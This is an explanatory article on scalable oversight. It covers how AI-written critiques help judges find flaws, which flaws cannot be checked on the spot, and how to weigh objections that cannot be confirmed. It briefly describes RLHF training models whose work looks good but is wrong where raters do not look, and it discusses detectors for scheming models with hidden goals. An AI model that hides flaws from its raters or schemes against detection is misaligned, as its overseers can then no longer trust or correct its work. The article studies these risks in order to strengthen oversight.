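# AI critiques of work whose flaws cannot be checked on the spot

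## How does a one-round AI critique help a judge, and what does it assume?

An AI critique is a list of objections that an AI model writes about a piece of work, usually another AI model's, to help someone judge it. Critiques are part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they struggle to evaluate unaided. For example, a person may take longer to check a large program than a model took to write it.

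In the simplest form of the method, an AI model answers a question. A critic, which may be a different model or another copy of the same one, reads the question and answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. A judge, either a person or a model standing in for a person, reads the objections and decides how good the answer is. In a one-round critique, the answering model cannot reply and the judge cannot ask the critic to explain. In debate, a better-known related method, two models argue against each other for several turns before the judge decides.

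*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model had to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king. The model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention a video game. The story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", so a reader can confirm the objection in seconds.

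The judge's verdict affects more than the one answer. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. Raters who overlook a flaw therefore reward it, and if they keep overlooking the same flaw, training can produce a model whose work looks good but is wrong where people do not look. This worry led Saunders and colleagues to critiques. Once a model is in use, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Programmers also give a verdict when they merge a model's code, as do managers when they follow its advice.

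### The rule and its assumptions

Saunders and colleagues wrote the rule down in its barest form: generate an answer, generate a critique of it, and let a human count the answer as good if and only if the critique is not helpful. A helpful critique is one that identifies a legitimate shortcoming. To see what this takes for granted, let $V(q,a,c)=1$ mean that the judge, after looking, confirms objection $c$ to answer $a$ to question $q$. The ideal version is then

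$$\text{accept } a \iff \text{there is no } c \text{ with } V(q,a,c)=1.$$

In practice, a judge cannot apply this test, because the judge sees only the few objections that one critic wrote. The judge can check only whether this critic produced a confirmable objection, not whether one exists. This substitution is harmless only if every answer that deserves rejection has some objection the judge would confirm, the critic finds that objection and can put it into words, and the judge does not accept objections to good answers. None of these conditions is guaranteed. Saunders and colleagues found, for instance, that their models could recognise some bad summaries without managing to say what was wrong with them. Confirming an objection must also be much easier than finding it, since otherwise the judge could find the objections without the critic.

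A flaw is *locally checkable* if the judge can confirm or refute it within the time of one evaluation by looking at a small part of the output or its sources. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines much the same idea for whole subject areas. It calls a domain witness-admitting if wrong answers in it have witnesses, meaning objects that certify an error and that someone can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a claimed lemma and a failing test case. Checking whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before can be routine even when certifying the whole proof is infeasible.

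The verifier in their scheme has a fixed budget of effort and marks each witness as upheld, rejected or unresolved. As long as the verifier never upholds an invalid witness, an upheld one shows that the answer is wrong. If no critic finds anything, that shows only that the answer survived these critics, this verifier and this budget.

The bare rule does not let judges mark an objection as "unresolved". If they count an objection they cannot settle as unhelpful, a bad answer is accepted whenever its flaws are hard to confirm. If they count it as helpful, a critic can get any answer rejected by raising objections too obscure to settle.

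### 3-SAT and the complexity analogy

The assumptions about objections can all hold exactly in a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, one of the test tasks Saunders and colleagues used. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". A solver has to find values for the variables that make every clause true. In their printed example, a model proposed values for nine variables, including $a$ = false, $f$ = false and $g$ = true. The critique cited a single clause, (not-$g$ or $f$ or $a$). All three parts of that clause are false under the proposed values, so the whole assignment fails. A judge who doesn't know how to solve such puzzles can confirm this by looking up the values of three variables.

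Every wrong assignment breaks at least one clause and no right assignment breaks any, so an assignment is acceptable exactly when no confirmable objection to it exists. The critic saves the judge little work here, because a patient judge could check the clauses one by one. It saves more when the answer is "this formula has no solution". With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to rule out, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all formulas, but a critic can refute the claim at once by giving one assignment that works.

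Saunders and colleagues generalise the point with an analogy that they take from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Treat the person as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, computer scientists' usual stand-in for "feasible", and treat the model as having unlimited computing power. Then ask which yes-or-no questions the person can settle with the model's help. If the person has to demonstrate answers for the model to imitate, the two get no further than the class P, which holds the questions that the person could have solved alone. If the person only evaluates answers that the model found, they reach NP (and its mirror image, co-NP), where a solution may be slow to find but is quick to check. A critic takes them a level higher, to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, made up of questions of the form

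$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

with $\varphi$ quick to compute. Read $x$ as an answer, $y$ as a critique and $\varphi(x,y)$ as "critique $y$ of answer $x$ does not hold up". The question is then whether there is an answer against which no recognisable critique exists, and the person's whole contribution is to compute $\varphi$. Each further round of exchange adds a level, and debates with polynomially many rounds reach PSPACE, a class that contains all of these levels.

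This ideal case assumes a critic strong enough to find any valid objection ("for all $y$") and a judge who can always tell quickly whether an objection is valid (a quick $\varphi$). Saunders and colleagues tested the bare rule on pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, using a model's helpfulness score in place of the human judge. Sampling more critiques and keeping the highest-scoring one made the rule better at picking the honest summary. But it never did as well as a model's direct prediction of whether a summary had flaws, and its performance seemed to level off below that. They caution that the scoring model may have favoured nitpicks, and that they are mainly interested in tasks where people find flaws harder to detect than they do here.

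### The two founding experiments

The main experiment by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used a looser arrangement, in which people read the critiques and then assessed the answer for themselves. The team fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of topic-based summaries, which are short accounts of what a story, Wikipedia entry or news article says about one topic. OpenAI paid labelers by the hour to write as many different critiques of each summary as they could. Labelers found about 50% more flaws in summaries shown with eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click, than in summaries they critiqued alone. In an earlier trial that varied the number of critiques, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

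Assisted labelers might raise more objections simply because they accept bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted in each. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra objections were about as sound as the rest.

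That is decent evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but weaker evidence that they help people reach the right verdict. Most of the increase came from minor errors. The researchers had first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two summaries. Critiques written by humans helped, but the improvements from model-written ones were too small to distinguish from noise.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code instead of summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded each one, so the researchers could compare how often different reviewers caught them. CriticGPT caught substantially more than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, who reported a median of five years' experience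 with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They also think better human reviewers surely exist. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, with fewer spurious objections than CriticGPT alone.

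They then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second contractor who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques found only 6% similarly poor. This comparison slightly favors the critique because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Part of the difference may come from the critic picking out the worse answers, which is useful but is not the same as helping a person see what is wrong with a given one. Most of these answers were also not code, and nobody had an independent record of their flaws.

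McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people reach the correct verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run any code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to get a pair that people found hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one try. The critic was an early GPT-4-sized model, so the result is a poor guide to what a critic could find today. Still, *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging a mostly correct AI, also concludes that meaningful assistance is hard to provide. In one of those studies, though, the assistance was guidance on how to research the AI's claims, not a list of objections.

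Both founding experiments mostly used short outputs whose flaws a reader could verify. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a public account of the summarisation work, acknowledges that summarising is not really a difficult task and that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (word fragments), and the evaluations included no multi-file programs. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because it is easier to tell whether a problem reported in code is real and important. They did not investigate bugs that span many lines and are hard to explain briefly.

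### Critics since 2025

Critics now handle much larger programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer at OpenAI that can search a whole code repository and run the code, and they say that CriticGPT suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. By October 2025 the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. A change does not prove that the comment was right, but these are people with a reason to ignore useless advice. The team weighed each finding by its expected value. Write $p$ for the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ for what a correct one saves, $H$ for the cost of having a person verify it and $F$ for the damage that a false alarm does. The reviewer should then show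 findings that maximise

$$pS - H - (1-p)F.$$

The middle term is the earlier condition on verification effort. When a finding takes almost no effort to verify, it can be worth showing even if it is doubtful. As verification takes more effort, only findings that are very likely correct and would bring a large benefit are still worth showing.

Other recent critics learn from automated checks. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a model that assesses the work of coding agents earns +1 when its yes-or-no verdict agrees with unit test results and −1 when it does not. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) learns from whether a program passes when run and, if it fails, from the kind of failure, such as a timeout or a syntax error.

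In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the judge and gave a weak model's critiques to the stronger model that had written the answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the strong model's first-try score rose from 71.67% to 75%, a difference of two problems. The gain was larger on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With sixteen attempts per problem, the strong model succeeded on 77.8% of problems without critiques and 90.8% with them. But it also succeeded on 88.0% when the critiques were chosen, where possible, because they had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a second try rather than from the content of the critique. For training, Jin and colleagues kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revised answer, which requires some way to tell which answers are correct.

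## What makes a flaw impossible to check on the spot?

The objections to the Minecraft summary and the 3-SAT solution were easy to confirm because the judge already had the evidence, and it fitted in a line or two. Many true objections are harder to settle. The evidence may not exist yet, or may take too much time or money to get. The flaw may not be in any single passage. People may also agree on every fact and still disagree about what follows from them. More time helps with only some of these problems.

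### Evidence the judge does not have

Suppose a company asks an AI model for a plan to sell its water filters abroad. In step five, two years into the plan, a local distributor takes over the warehouses. A critic objects that no distributor will accept the terms. The judge can look up what terms distributors have accepted before, which helps a little, but the company could confirm the objection only by carrying out the first four steps and then making the offer. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a similar problem with training AI models to devise business strategies. It is easy to measure eventually whether a strategy made money, but the result takes a long time to arrive and there are few such cases to learn from.

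Even waiting may not show whether the critic was right. If the company rewrites step five because of the objection, or the plan fails at step three, nobody makes the original offer and the objection is never tested.

Evidence can also be out of reach because producing it takes too much time or money. An AI-written paper might report that a new training method makes language models more honest, and a critic might object that the models trained this way also saw more data, which could explain the improvement. The judge can confirm from the methods section that the amounts of data differed, but testing whether that difference produced the result requires training the models again on equal amounts of data, which could take weeks. Carlsmith expects the time and money needed to rise quickly if researchers ever have to compare many ways of pre-training a model, the stage in which it first learns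 from large amounts of text.

How hard a flaw is to check depends on the judge's tools. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues could run the code and consult reference manuals, but those who had to choose between two programs could not. A contractor who can run a program can confirm in seconds that it crashes on an empty list, while one who can't has to trace the code by hand.

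Some tests are too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient is a direct test, but if the drug fails the patient may die. An experiment in a petri dish harms nobody, but the result may not hold in a human body. If a critic objects that an AI system would turn on its operators given the chance, testing that directly means giving it the chance. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike, who co-authored both founding experiments, similarly says he would not want to let an AI agent carry out a long task just to see whether it harms someone.

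### Flaws with no single location

Imagine a 200-page design for a hospital's records system. On page 12, the system deletes the records of inactive patients after seven years. On page 160, a feature for spotting inherited diseases relies on twenty years of family history. A critic objects that the two sections conflict. If the critic quotes both passages, the judge can compare them in a minute. But another section may move old records to an archive that the feature can read, or define "inactive" so that patients with relatives on file never qualify. To confirm the conflict, the judge has to rule out every such exception, which means reading most of the design.

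In other cases no single passage is wrong. For example, ten components may each respond fast enough alone but be too slow together, so someone has to run the whole system to see the problem.

CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted section of the answer, with about four sections per critique in its standard setting, so its format suited flaws that a critic can point to. Because McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, we can infer little from their detection rates about how well a critic would do on the hospital design, or whether a judge could confirm what it found.

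An omission has no location either, but it can still be easy to confirm. The Minecraft critique was about an omission, and the story showed what the summary should have mentioned. Advice often has no such source to compare it with. Suppose a clinic asks how to reduce missed appointments, and an AI model compares text reminders, phone calls and fees. A critic objects that the model never considered same-day booking, which the critic says would work better. The judge can confirm that the answer omits same-day booking. But every answer leaves out countless options, and this omission is a serious flaw only if same-day booking beats the recommended option. To find that out, someone has to work through its costs and effects in as much detail as those of the other options, and perhaps try it at the clinic, which means redoing much of the original task.

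People who judge critiques have the same difficulty. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors whether each critique was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem. They planted bugs partly because they expected contractors to struggle to notice what a critique had missed. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they also saw a description of a known bug, but such a description only helps them notice the omission of a bug that someone has already found.

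### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the verdict

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses assessments of whether an AI system is scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. One question in such an assessment is how relevant a given experiment is to the system.

For example, an AI model might conclude that a new system is not scheming, partly because a detector caught a smaller model that researchers had trained to hide a goal. A critic objects that the smaller model learned to do this by training on examples the researchers wrote. The critic argues that the detector might not work the same way on a system that learned to scheme without such examples, so the experiment is barely relevant to the conclusion. The judge can verify every detail of the experiment and still not know how much weight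 to give it. The most direct check would be to try the detector on a system that learned to scheme without such examples, but researchers may not have a system they know did so. They could test how well the detector carries over between other kinds of model, but someone would still have to judge how relevant those tests were.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that misjudging the relevance of one experiment could invalidate any safety assessment that cites it. Breaking a large question into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for such judgments, since experts will also disagree on some of the smaller questions. It still helps if people judge the smaller questions more reliably than the large one, but whether they do in alignment research is an open question.

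When a critique disputes values, there may be no hidden fact to discover. Suppose a town asks an AI model what to build on an empty site, and the model recommends offices because they would bring in the most tax. A critic objects that the town needs homes more than revenue. If the town asked for the most revenue, the judge can reread the request and dismiss the objection. If the request left the goal open, no measurement will settle the dispute, and someone with the authority to decide must choose between homes and revenue.

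Saunders and colleagues count this among the limits of their method. When the people judging have different preferences, every answer may be open to criticism unless someone specifies how to resolve the disagreement. Without that, both the offices and the homes would fail under their rule, because some residents want homes and others want revenue. They also think critiques could help here, because each person could pick out the objections that matter to them without having to find them all. Some apparent disagreements about values come from missing information. A person who lets a slur pass because they don't recognise it may change their mind once a critique explains it.

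### Fuzzy tasks and uncheckable flaws

Researchers more often classify whole tasks than individual flaws. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Leike's essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* (2024). Success on crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out the implications of a research paper, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

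Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, although *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing AI models on software tasks, describes fuzzy tasks as hard to evaluate. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, yet people recognise one at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a narrower term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for those on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. They count writing as easy to supervise, since people can give reliable feedback on it. In his 2024 talk, Leike likewise described choosing the better of two AI replies as a fuzzy question, and said that paid human raters could still answer such questions, though he expected that to change.

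A question can also be clear-cut but impossible to settle today. The distributor in the water-filter plan will either sign or refuse, and nobody will dispute which happened, but the answer won't be known until the distributor decides.

Disagreement among experts is a poor test of whether their judgment is flawed. TASTE, a benchmark by Anthropic, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Its makers estimate that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They looked for cases on which people agree, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs is presumably lower. But higher agreement would not show that the researchers were right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists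 widely accepted it, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed, with little dissent, to dismiss a correct objection to the aether.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, in what he calls a highly simplified picture. In "number go up" domains, researchers try to improve a precise quantity, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. In normal science, in which he includes physics and biology, people also ask whether an experiment was worth doing and how to interpret it. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks scientists have a fairly good record of answering them, because they can test ideas against new data and use formal methods such as mathematical proof. Evaluation is harder where these tools are weaker, as in economics,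 where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments.

Carlsmith's remaining category is conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, without ever getting to see the answer. He considers the human record here fairly weak and points to disagreements that persist for a very long time. Some conceptual questions can become testable, though. Researchers first discussed deceptive AI systems largely in theory, and more capable models have since let them test some of those ideas.

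Carlsmith's categories are a better guide to whether a field will eventually correct a mistake than to whether a judge can confirm an objection on the spot. Biologists may expose a confounded result within a few years, but a judge with an hour to assess the paper can't wait for that. A work of philosophy, meanwhile, can contain a misquotation that anyone with the original book can confirm in a minute. The same output can have both kinds of flaw, so knowing the kind of task does not tell a judge which objections can be checked on the spot.

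### When checking leads back to the original question

If an objection is itself hard to judge, a second round of assistance might help with that, and so on. Write $q_0$ for the original question, $q_1$ for the question of whether the objection holds, $q_2$ for whatever has to be settled to answer $q_1$, and $d$ for difficulty. The chain helps if the questions keep getting easier until the judge can answer one within the available budget $B$:

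$$d(q_0) > d(q_1) > \dots > d(q_k), \qquad d(q_k) \le B.$$

Saunders and colleagues give an example where this may fail. Judging a proposal for solving climate change may raise complex economic questions, whose answers may require predictions about the effects of climate change. Suppose the proposal is a high carbon tax, and the critic objects that it would cost poor countries more than it saves them. To check this, the judge needs a forecast of those countries' economies, which depends on how much warming will damage their harvests. The damage depends partly on how well the tax works, which was part of the original question. An economist can model the economy and the climate together, but the dispute is then about the model's assumptions.

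Saunders and colleagues offer the example in two sentences and did not test it. One of their measurements suggests that judging critiques is not automatically easier than judging answers, even on a simple task. Their labelers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than when they compared two answers. This is only weak evidence against the method, because ranking two critiques differs from confirming one, and two true objections can be hard to rank.

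A critic can sometimes suggest a cheaper test. The table lists the kind of check that would settle each objection more fully.

| Why the flaw resists checking | Example of an objection | Kind of check it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence lies in the future | No distributor will accept the terms in step five | Carry out the plan up to that step and see; until then, compare it with similar past cases |
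| The test is expensive or unsafe | Extra training data explains the improvement | Repeat the experiment with equal data; where the direct test is dangerous, use a safer substitute and judge how well it tracks the real thing |
| The flaw is spread over many parts | The deletion rule conflicts with the family-history feature | Trace everything that connects the parts, or run the whole system |
| The flaw is an omission | The advice never considered same-day booking, which would work better | Develop the missing option in equal detail and compare |
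| It turns on weight or relevance | Catching a model trained to hide a goal says little about the new system | Find out whether results carry over from one case to the other, then make an expert judgment about what remains |
| It turns on values | The town needs homes more than revenue | Ask whoever has the authority to set the goal, or agree on a way to resolve the disagreement |

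## How much should an objection that cannot be confirmed change a judge's mind?

A judge who can't carry out any of these checks can still treat the fact that the critic objected as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic raises similar objections to flawed work and to sound work.

Write $F$ for "the plan has a serious flaw" and $O$ for "the critic raises a serious-sounding objection". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

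$$\frac{P(F\mid O)}{P(\text{not }F\mid O)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(O\mid F)}{P(O\mid \text{not }F)}.$$

The left side is the odds of a flaw after the objection. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often the critic objects to flawed plans divided by how often it objects to sound ones. If the critic objects to both equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

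Suppose that 30 out of 100 plans are flawed, and that the critic objects to 80% of flawed plans and 60% of sound ones. It then objects to 24 flawed plans and 42 sound ones, so a plan with an objection has a 24 in 66 (36%) chance of being flawed. The objection raises the judge's estimate by only six points. The critic does not object to the other 6 flawed plans and 28 sound ones, so a plan without an objection has an 18% chance of being flawed. The lack of an objection therefore changes the estimate more, lowering it by 12 points.

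The objection may be detailed and well argued, but that should count for more only if the critic argues less well against sound plans.

### What a check adds

Suppose the judge can check the objection, but imperfectly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an objection to a flawed plan always names the real flaw, so an objection is true exactly when the plan is flawed. If the judge upholds 95% of true objections and 5% of false ones, a plan with an upheld objection has a 92% chance of being flawed. With the same critic but a judge who upholds 60% of true objections and 40% of false ones, the chance is only 46%.

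A judge who upholds true and false objections equally often is back at 36%, however convincing the objections seem. Saunders and colleagues warn that misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones. Their planted flaws avoided this problem because the person who wrote a misleading summary knew what was wrong with it, but nobody has that knowledge about a five-year business plan.

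The critic's rates, 80% and 60% in the example, are also hard to estimate without knowing which plans were flawed. A judge could test the critic on old plans whose results are known and assume it does about as well on new ones. But the critic may have read how the old plans turned out, and flaws that showed up in results may be easier to spot than flaws that never did.

### When it pays to act on an objection

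Whether to reject a plan also depends on the stakes. Say that a sound plan is worth +100, a flawed one costs 200, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. If $p$ is the chance of a flaw, accepting the plan pays on average when

$$100(1-p)-200p>0,$$

which means when $p$ is below one third. An unchecked objection takes the judge from 30% to 36%, just over the line, so rejecting the plan is right, but only barely. The table compares the judge's options for 100 plans, of which 70 are sound.

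| What the judge does | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | Average value per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every plan | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Reject every plan with an objection | 28 | 6 | 16 |
| Check, upholding 60% of true objections and 40% of false ones | 53.2 | 15.6 | 22 |
| Check, upholding 95% of true objections and 5% of false ones | 67.9 | 7.2 | 53.5 |
| Check every objection perfectly | 70 | 6 | 58 |

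In every 100 plans, the critic objects to 42 sound ones and 24 flawed ones. Rejecting all 66 without checking gains 6 per plan over ignoring the critic. Perfect checking gains another 42 per plan, so a perfect check is worth about 64 per objection, while the poor check is worth only about 9.

The gain from unchecked objections also depends on how many plans are flawed. If only 20% are, an objection raises the chance that a plan is flawed to 25%, still below the one-third needed to justify rejecting it. A judge who rejects those plans anyway earns 24 per plan, compared with 40 for accepting everything. With these stakes, the critic's unchecked opinion should affect the decision only if between 27% and 50% of plans are flawed. Below that range, the judge should accept plans despite objections, and above it, the judge should reject them even when the critic is silent.

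The value of perfect checking also depends on the assumption that the critic names the real flaw. Suppose half of its objections to flawed plans are about something harmless. A judge who checks perfectly will correctly dismiss these objections and then accept the flawed plans, even though a plan can be unsound when the objection to it is wrong. This lowers the value of perfect checking from 58 to 34.

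When flaws are rare, even an accurate critic produces mostly false alarms. If one output in a thousand is bad, and a critic flags every bad output and 1% of good ones, about 9% of its flags are correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 automated evaluators for an educational AI product, reports that as real failures became rare, even a false-positive rate as low as 1% produced far more false flags than real failures and overwhelmed the analysts reviewing them. The team softened the evaluators' instructions, and kept a set of severe failures that should always be flagged to check that the new instructions weren't too lenient.

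A critic can also leave its user worse off than no critic would. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, tested this on software that searches for a good prediction model for a table of data. In each of eight rounds, a language model read the results so far, assessed them and chose the next of 96 candidates to try. The control picked candidates at random, and both searches kept the best candidate they had found. With an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The researchers measured results by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The typical loss was about 0.03, but on one dataset the score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even an ideal critic could have gained only about 0.005.

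Du and colleagues explain the loss by the kind of errors a critic makes. Random errors cost almost nothing, because they leave the search about as good as random choice. Errors that keep pushing the search in a bad direction use up its rounds. In their idealised model, the critic can help only if

$$q(m-1)>\beta,$$

where $q$ is how often its guidance is competent, $\beta$ is how often it is systematically misleading, and $m$ is roughly how many random tries a round of good guidance is worth. A misleading round is worth nothing and any other round is worth one try.

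Stronger critics generally did less harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random choice on six datasets, although a 70-billion-parameter model fell below random choice on five of the six. The original critic's harm also mostly disappeared on three datasets when the search had more candidates and more rounds. The experiment can't separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the choice that followed, because one response contained both. The design is still useful for testing critics on plans or advice, because it measures whether people end up with better results than they would have without the critic.

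### Critics that always find something

A critic instructed to find fault with everything will object to every plan, whether flawed or sound. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fact that it objected is no evidence that the plan is flawed. The content of the objection may still help, since the judge can easily check a claim that step four adds up its costs wrongly. If the judge can't check the content, the only remaining clue is whether the critic's objections to flawed plans read differently from its objections to sound ones.

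Saunders and colleagues required their critic to write a criticism on the critique task even if the answer was perfect. A separate "critiqueability" score gave the model's probability that the answer had any flaw, and they point out that this score could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique.

A judge may learn little about a research paper from the number of objections in an AI review. For *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had language models review papers from two machine learning conferences. In the 2025 reviews, DeepSeek-V3 listed an average of 4.30 weaknesses for accepted papers and 4.36 for rejected ones, while GPT-5 listed 9.78 and 10.64. Human reviewers listed 5.24 and 5.93, so counting their objections would not have helped much either. Relative to how much the counts varied between reviews, GPT-5's difference was larger than the humans'. Conference decisions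 are also only a rough measure of whether a paper is sound.

A true objection can also be weak evidence about what the judge wants to know. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, asked GPT-5.4 to assess derivations written by a much smaller model, without telling it which answers were correct. GPT-5.4 rejected 181 of the 195 derivations that reached the correct answer. For a judge who started at 50%, a rejection could therefore raise the probability of a wrong answer to at most 52%, even if GPT-5.4 rejected every derivation with a wrong answer. But human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, which suggests that the smaller model often reached the right number by bad reasoning. The objections may therefore be very useful to a judge who needs a valid proof, even though they barely help one who needs only the number.

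### Severity scores and the option to stay silent

A critic that can say "no serious objection" gives the judge a reason to accept some plans. Without that option, the critic would always object, and the judge in the example above would get 10 instead of 16.

Confidence scores can make objections more informative. Suppose the critic raises high-confidence objections to 50% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, and low-confidence objections to 30% of flawed plans and 50% of sound ones. Overall, it still objects to 80% of flawed plans and 60% of sound ones. A plan with a high-confidence objection now has a 68% chance of being flawed, while a plan with a low-confidence objection has a 20% chance, which is lower than the judge's starting estimate. A judge who rejects only plans with high-confidence objections earns 33 per plan, about twice as much as before, without confirming any of the objections.

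For this to work, the judge has to know what the scores mean. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the critic is right, so that about 70% of the plans it scores at 70% are flawed. Useful scores also have to differ between flawed and sound work. A critic that attached "36%" to every objection in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the judge tell one objection from another. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), human ratings distinguished the papers that a conference chose for talks from those it chose for posters, but none of the language models' ratings did.

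Some of the information is lost when a model has to state a single score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe two attempts at speeding up a database query. Both new queries ran faster, but only one attempt had confirmed on the real database that the new query returned the same results. The model judging them noticed this, but expressed the difference in hedged phrases such as "slightly cleaner". Ordinary whole-number scores led to ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged over the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it:

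$$R=\sum_g p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the probability of score $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. As they took more of the possible scores into account, from one up to twenty, the successful attempt received the higher score in 77.5% of pairs instead of 73.1%. This shows better ranking, not calibration. It doesn't tell a judge that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success, and on Terminal-Bench the researchers knew which attempts had succeeded.

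### The discriminator-critique gap

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad but not explain why. Saunders and colleagues compare this to telling cats from dogs, which people do easily without being able to say why a particular photo shows a cat. They measured the difference by comparing how well models generate answers ($G$), discriminate between good and bad ones ($D$), and critique them ($C$).

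To put all three on the same scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each ability produces. $G$ is the average quality of a single answer. For $D$, the model writes two answers to the same question and the researchers keep the one its critiqueability score rates as less likely to be flawed. For $C$, the model again writes two answers, along with a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe critique. The gaps are then

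$$\text{GD}=D-G,\qquad \text{GC}=C-G,\qquad \text{CD}=D-C.$$

The last is the discriminator-critique gap. A large value means the model's verdicts are better than its critiques at picking out good answers. The gap can come from weak critiques of bad answers or convincing critiques of good ones.

Choosing an answer using either the model's verdicts or its critiques beat taking a single answer, except where the models couldn't do the task at all. Verdicts worked better for summaries and 3-SAT puzzles, while critiques worked better for adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the advantage of verdicts stayed about the same as the models became more capable. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer reduced that advantage but didn't seem to eliminate it.

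A person, or a program on the artificial tasks, checked each critique before it counted. The model could therefore guess that a certain digit was wrong, knowing that a mistaken guess would be rejected. Saunders and colleagues give this as a reason why critiques could do better. They would lose this advantage if nobody could check the objections, because mistaken guesses would count too.

Unspoken knowledge about flaws doesn't explain the whole gap on summaries either. The model may have identified which labeler wrote an answer by its style and inferred that this labeler's answers tended to have problems. That would improve its verdict without giving it anything to report to the judge about the particular answer. The measurements also used labelers as the standard of quality, and the same labelers missed many flaws when working without help.

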